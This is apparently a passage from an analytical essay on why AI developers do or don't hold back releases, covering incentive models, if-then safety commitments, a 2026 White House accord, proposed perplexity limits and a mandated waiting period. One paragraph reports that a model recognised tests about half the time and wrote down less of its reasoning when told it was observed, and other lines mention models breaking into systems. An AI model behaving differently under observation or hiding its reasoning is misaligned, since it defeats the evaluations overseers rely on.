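If concern for strangers were the main motive, developers would often hold back before anything had gone wrong. They would be most willing to do so when they had a long lead, because no rival would then cause the same harm anyway. The decision to hold back Mythos fits this pattern best. The decisions to hold back GPT-2 and the first Claude also fit, but the GPT-2 decision cost almost nothing and the cost of the Claude decision is unknown. OpenAI's pauses fit poorly because they followed accidents and came when a rival was close.

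A developer that cared only about its reputation would spend on precautions that people hear about and neglect the rest. Google seems to fit this pattern, since it said nothing about Gemini's break-ins until a newspaper asked. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions a similar reading of Amodei's September essay as marketing before the share sale, but he prefers to take the essay at face value. Reputation explains Anthropic's training delay less well, because the company first disclosed it among 93 pages of risks to investors, an unlikely place to seek public credit.

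Fear of liability should make developers most careful about harms that a victim can trace to them. A break-in by a company's own model is easy to trace, so liability could account for the pauses of August and September. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors people might sue it over harm its models cause. Liability is a poor explanation for the 14-day wait, because a lawsuit seems unlikely over a model that helped build its successor two weeks too soon. Fear of liability also did not lead OpenAI to allow more time for testing GPT-4o.

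Incidents best explain when developers held back. Apart from Mythos and the refusal of the government's terms, every case of restraint from 2026 described here came after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. But caution after an incident doesn't reveal the motive. An incident makes a selfish executive worry more about lawsuits and an altruistic one worry more about harm to strangers, so b and D both rise. In his September essay, Amodei gave the summer's events as a reason for changing his mind about pacing and said that Anthropic has always tried to put prudence over profit.

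None of the 2026 pauses with a known length lasted longer than the few months that usually separate the leading developers. This would be consistent with competition limiting how long even a caring developer will wait, but the pauses would also have been short if the problems took only a few weeks to fix. The Mythos pause is the closest to a test of whether competition sets such a limit, because Anthropic kept waiting while its lead shrank, and then released the model.

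### The decisions nobody hears about

These cases are a poor sample of what developers do, because companies choose which decisions to publicise. Suppose a developer makes 20 releases, delaying four for safety and cutting tests short on eight. It announces three of the delays, and a journalist discovers one of the shortened tests. Outsiders then see three times as many delays as shortened tests, although the developer actually cut tests short twice as often as it delayed a release.

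Companies also hide some of their sacrifices. They rarely announce that they turned down a customer or abandoned a dangerous line of research, and an announcement might point competitors to that customer or research. Amodei didn't describe the cost of holding back Mythos until October, months after the decision. The public knows about Model 2 because a risk report happened to mention it. The public record therefore doesn't always make developers look better than they are, though a company has more reason to reveal a sacrifice than a shortcut.

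Outside evaluators have not solved this problem. Four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that it was improving its models roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from their published report. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said it was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). A dishonest company could give the same reason for secrecy that an honest one has.

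METR also needs the company's permission to be there, so it may hesitate to offend the company. thezvi thinks developers have already given evaluators less access than they promised, partly because full access is hard to provide while protecting trade secrets. From the decisions he can see, he judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes does not. Anthropic's hidden decisions could make that judgment more or less favorable.

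## Do conditional promises and common rules make restraint last?

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers work to comparable standards. It gives as an example its September 2026 pause in training its most capable models. OpenAI wants shared standards so that the more careful developers don't fall behind. A conditional cooperator, who will make sacrifices if others do too, would also ask for shared standards.

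### How sure does a developer need to be?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out when it makes sense for a developer to rely on a rival. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. Let p be the probability, in the developer's opinion, that its rival will hold back. The developer does better by holding back too if

pM + (1 − p)A > pG + (1 − p)N

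Here M is what mutual restraint is worth to the developer, and A is what it gets from holding back alone. G is its gain from releasing while the rival holds back, and N is what it gets if neither holds back. If M is greater than G and N is greater than A, the developer needs p to be above

(N − A)/[(N − A) + (M − G)]

In the earlier example of two developers, a selfish developer earned more by releasing whether or not its rival held back, so no amount of trust would have made it hold back. Suppose instead that it dislikes inequality, with α and β both equal to 0.5. Then M is 100, A is 30, G is 90 and N is 80, and the developer will hold back only if it is at least 83% sure that its rival will too.

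Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is high trust, which means a higher p. The other four change the payoffs, and the table shows how the required confidence changes when each payoff moves by 20.

| Factor | Change | A possible cause | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 83% |
| Shared upside | M rises to 120 | Customers trust the whole industry more | 63% |
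| Low exposure | A rises to 50 | Customers stay with a careful developer during a delay | 75% |
| Low advantage | G falls to 70 | Regulators fine a developer that cuts corners | 63% |
| Shared downside | N falls to 60 | Both developers expect a race to end in an accident | 75% |

M and G matter more here because they are the developer's payoffs if its rival holds back, which the developer already thinks will probably happen.

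Several rivals are harder to trust than one. If any one of four rivals could spoil the arrangement, a developer that is 95% sure each will keep to it is only 81% sure that all four will, assuming they decide independently. That developer would release in the case shown in the first row of the table.

A developer also has more reason to trust a rival when it sees that rival trusting it more, and suspicion spreads in the same way. Askell and colleagues therefore think developers gain by being open about their plans and by forgiving an occasional lapse that may have been a misunderstanding. Repeated dealings help too, because a developer that cheats can lose its rivals' future cooperation. But safety work comes in degrees, and an agreement may not specify exactly how much is required, so a company can't always tell whether a rival has broken it.

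For most of their analysis, Askell and colleagues assume companies seek only profit. They consider this a worst case and say other motives will rarely push against responsible development. That seems too optimistic, given that OpenAI's founders wanted to build AGI before Google did. Askell and colleagues also warn that assuming companies seek only profit can be self-fulfilling, because a developer that thinks its rivals care only about money has less reason to expect restraint from them.

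### Promises with conditions attached

At first, most developers' safety promises depended on what their own models could do. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls these if-then commitments: if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and will delay the model if necessary. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would first have to make sure customers could not easily get that help. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would publish one.

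In 2025, OpenAI updated its framework to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Atlas Daily reported in 2026 that the company had rewritten its safety pledge and said it would race its rivals.

People with quite different motives could want such a clause. A pure altruist might want it because holding back prevents less harm once a rival has released something just as dangerous. A conditional cooperator doesn't want to be the only one holding back, and a selfish executive wants permission to stop.

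The clause could even make rivals more careful. A company that cuts corners expects to win customers from the careful ones, and it will win fewer if they soon cut corners too. With the payoffs above, suppose that OpenAI followed a careless rival halfway through the time the rival would otherwise have had the advantage. The rival's G would fall from 90 to 85, and it would need to be 77% sure that OpenAI would hold back before doing so itself, instead of 83%.

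If this deterrent fails, the public faces two poorly protected systems instead of one. If every developer had such a clause, one careless release would free them all from their promises, much as the most reckless developer determines the risk in Polborn's model. OpenAI also has to judge for itself how dangerous a rival's system is and how good the rival's safeguards are, and people in Di Tella and Pérez-Truglia's experiment thought worse of others when they stood to gain from doing so.

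If-then commitments also depend on tests that can show what a model is able and inclined to do. 80,000 Hours says that OpenAI's Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. A company can keep to the literal terms of an if-then commitment in such a case, because nobody has shown that the commitment's condition has been met.

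Karnofsky suggests that developers prepare the hardest tests they could use in principle, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Such a test would be expensive but would come close to measuring the real danger. He deliberately does not address how anyone would enforce the commitments.

So far nobody outside the companies has enforced these promises, and the companies have a patchy record of keeping them, as their late safety reports showed. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's law, SB 53, alongside its own safety policy. He takes this as proof that a company will, if necessary, write one document for the law and another for its real decisions. A more charitable explanation is that lawyers want a legal document to promise only what the law requires. Either way, he doubts anyone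 can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game.

Other industries have had mixed results with voluntary rules. Askell and colleagues compare the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear operators inspect one another's plants and share good practice. Most observers consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One likely reason is that a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can monitor it and impose real penalties.

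### The White House Accord

The main common commitment among US developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company agreed to four layers of control:

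- controls that monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- an independent committee of its board that receives the results and makes sure the company fixes any problems

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance.

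A team and an auditor cost a frontier developer very little, and none of the four layers specifies when it must delay a model. The Accord also gives each company only slightly more reason to trust the others. Rivals will know that a company has an auditor, but the auditor reports to that company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document names no common auditor or testing method, so one company's clean audit may mean much less than another's. The companies did agree to meet regularly to update their standards, which could narrow the differences.

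Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the agreement a step towards self-regulation that is good in many ways but leaves some questions open. The agreement may also have more legal force than its voluntary form suggests, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and breaking a public promise can count as deception.

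### A limit on how well models predict

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a stricter kind of rule on 22 November. Developers would agree not to exceed a certain level of capability until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

His main yardstick is how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity is

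L = −(1/T) × Σ log pₜ

where T is the number of tokens in the test and pₜ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that predicts better has a lower L.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's own test. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7. He hasn't said where the first limit should be or when it should take effect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

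Developers are hard to compare, partly because OpenAI takes its test from private code that rivals can't use. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, also points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word, which lowers its average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80. If one developer divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the first model scores 0.80 and the second 0.62, so the second would seem to be far past the danger zone. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this particular problem.

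Models can also become more capable without predicting text better, for example by reasoning for longer before they answer. A limit on log-perplexity alone would encourage developers to improve their models in those ways. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and wants to combine log-perplexity with other measurements.

If the measurements worked, the rule could prevent far more harm than one company's pause, because no participant would continue past the limit while another waited. Rivals would also learn what a developer had achieved in training, perhaps months before a release. That matters because, in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, firms find restraint harder to sustain when progress stays hidden for longer. Somebody would still have to check the figures, because a company that wanted to pass the limit would have a reason to misreport them.

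OpenAI published its own scores first, which gave competitors a clearer view of where it stood. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks the company for doing this to its own real disadvantage. Publishing first is a small example of what a conditional cooperator might do to earn trust. In another essay, Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared standards exist, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. When The Vanguard USA published its report, no other developer had publicly agreed to his limits.

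### A wait before one model helps build the next

Amodei wants a law instead of an agreement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the plan he published on 30 November. A developer with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, but could use it for safety work immediately. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block a model that passed certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety, but Amodei proposes no figures for those thresholds.

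The wait is much longer than the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. Over the six further generations of models that Häggström assumed, it would total 360 to 540 days, compared with 84 days for Anthropic's wait. The actual delay would be shorter because research would continue with older models.

A developer could keep selling its new model during the wait, so it would lose less revenue than by postponing a release. It would instead give up speed in research, where rivals can't see what it is doing. Amodei therefore combines the wait with evaluators who work inside each company and have the same access as employees. In his September essay, he called them the key to making any promise about pacing verifiable. The evaluators would have to decide, among other things, which research counts as safety work and when a model is "much more capable" than the last. A developer could avoid the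 wait by improving its models in many small steps, unless the evaluators added the steps together.

| Rule | Cost to a developer | Harm prevented | What rivals can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | A team, an auditor and some management time | Depends on whether the company acts on what its auditor finds | That the company has an auditor |
| Pachocki's common limits | Possibly a long halt, but rivals halt too | Large, if all the leading developers join | Progress in training, if the scores are comparable and honest |
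| Amodei's waiting period | Slower research, while sales continue | Slower self-improvement across the industry | Little, unless evaluators report it |

A rule that binds every developer can matter even if none becomes more altruistic. In the example from the first section, a developer facing competition would delay only if it valued strangers' losses at 1.75 times its own. If a law made every developer wait, the cost of waiting would fall from $400 million to $200 million because no customers would leave for a rival, and the harm prevented would rise from $200 million to $1 billion because no rival would cause it. The developer would then favor waiting if it valued strangers' losses at just 0.15 times its own. A developer that valued them at 0.2 times its own would therefore refuse to wait alone but support the law, and these two positions are consistent.

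### Conditional cooperation or regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or one company in it, gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, accuses Amodei of attempting this. It argues that Anthropic would keep selling AI under rules that slowed its competitors, and that the outside auditors would come from a safety movement with close financial and personal ties to the company.

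The example shows why support for a law can't establish that a developer's motives are altruistic. If the law cost Anthropic's rivals more than it cost Anthropic, and Anthropic gained $250 million of business from them as a result, its private return would rise from $50 million to $300 million. That is more than the $200 million cost, so Anthropic would support the law even if its managers cared nothing for strangers. Selfish support for a law doesn't have to involve capture, either. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms that care only about themselves can want rules because a disaster would hurt them too.

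Some details of Amodei's plan are unusual for a company that wants protection from competitors. Regulatory capture often produces rules that small firms can't afford to follow, but his rules would apply only to frontier developers. The plan would also let states pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still be sued for harm it caused. thezvi, who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agrees with him on both state laws and liability.

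Anthropic leads the race or is close to it, so it would also benefit from a rule that slowed everyone equally, which would tend to preserve its position. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf agrees with him that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but thinks this is a reason not to let the industry police itself. Some politicians think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

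A company's support for a rule would be better evidence if the rule hurt that company more than its rivals. The waiting period could be such a rule, depending on how lawmakers write it. If each developer had to wait whenever it greatly improved on its own last model, the leader would keep its lead. If only a developer that surpassed the world's best model had to wait, its rivals would gain up to 90 days on it. A leading company that supported the second version would be offering to give up some of its advantage. After falling behind, the same company might support it for selfish reasons, so its support would be weaker evidence.

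Anthropic's choice of evaluators would also be evidence of its motives. If Hot Air is right, Anthropic is likely to resist auditors whom it did not choose or pay and who have no ties to its founders. A company's private lobbying is better evidence of its motives than its chief executive's essays, because the company expects fewer people to read it. Mowshowitz has already accused Anthropic of opposing modest measures that it might have been expected to welcome.

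thezvi would like Amodei to answer a hypothetical question: would he want an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined, including those in China? In his latest essay Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, but also because he expects great benefits from AI and believes that developers can build it safely. The first objection would disappear if everyone paused, and the other two would remain. An altruist could hold all three, so a "no" wouldn't show that he was insincere. It would show that rivals are only part of what keeps Anthropic from stopping.

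How a company behaved after a common rule took effect would be the hardest evidence to fake about whether its conditional promise was sincere. A conditional cooperator that could see its rivals complying would comply too and have no further reason to object, while a company that had used its rivals as an excuse would need a different excuse for not complying.

### What rivals may lawfully agree

Developers could make Pachocki's limits work without a new law by agreeing on them, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, largely to stop them from colluding at their customers' expense. If three developers agree to release their next models six months late, their customers use older models for longer, and the developers may earn more from those models. A cartel that cared only about profit could sign the same agreement and call it a safety measure. In Dewatripont and Tirole's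 model, such a cartel would raise profits without making anyone more careful.

It is unclear when antitrust law allows competitors to agree to slow down for safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of experts whether an agreement between competitors that safety requires slowing new capabilities is ordinary cooperation or needs special protection. One answer offered to the panel was that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrowly drawn safety agreements. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission last issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and were revising them by July, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026). Amodei has said that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need the government's support.

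An agreement to share the results of safety tests is easier to defend than one about release dates, because it harms customers much less. But a developer that will wait only if its rivals do most needs to know their release dates. It can announce that it will wait and hope that others follow, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait, but this doesn't commit its rivals to anything. A law requiring every company to wait avoids the problem, because the companies don't have to make an agreement with one another.

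### Rivals abroad

An American law would not bind developers in China, and no Chinese company signed the Accord. Askell and colleagues noted that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so a strict national law might move some of the work elsewhere instead of making it safer.

How much this matters depends on the size of the American lead. Suppose the best Chinese developers are nine months behind, and each generation of American models loses 75 days to a waiting period. If the Chinese developers kept their pace, they would catch up during the fourth generation. That estimate is pessimistic, because followers who learn by copying the leader slow down when the leader does. Even on that estimate, American developers could wait a few times before they needed any agreement with China. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei implies and that there are other ways to restrain China.

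Amodei wants to protect the American lead by restricting chip exports to China and limiting Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. This would buy time for American restraint, but it could also make the Chinese government less willing to cooperate. His plan does include talks with China, and he says those talks must take seriously how hard it is to check whether each side complies. The White House has taken a first step by setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

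In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan want the US government to prepare for pacing before it decides whether pacing is necessary. They favour measures that would do little damage if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. A reliable way to check what a foreign developer is training would be one such measure. Without it, even a government that wanted to hold back would have to guess whether the other side was doing the same.
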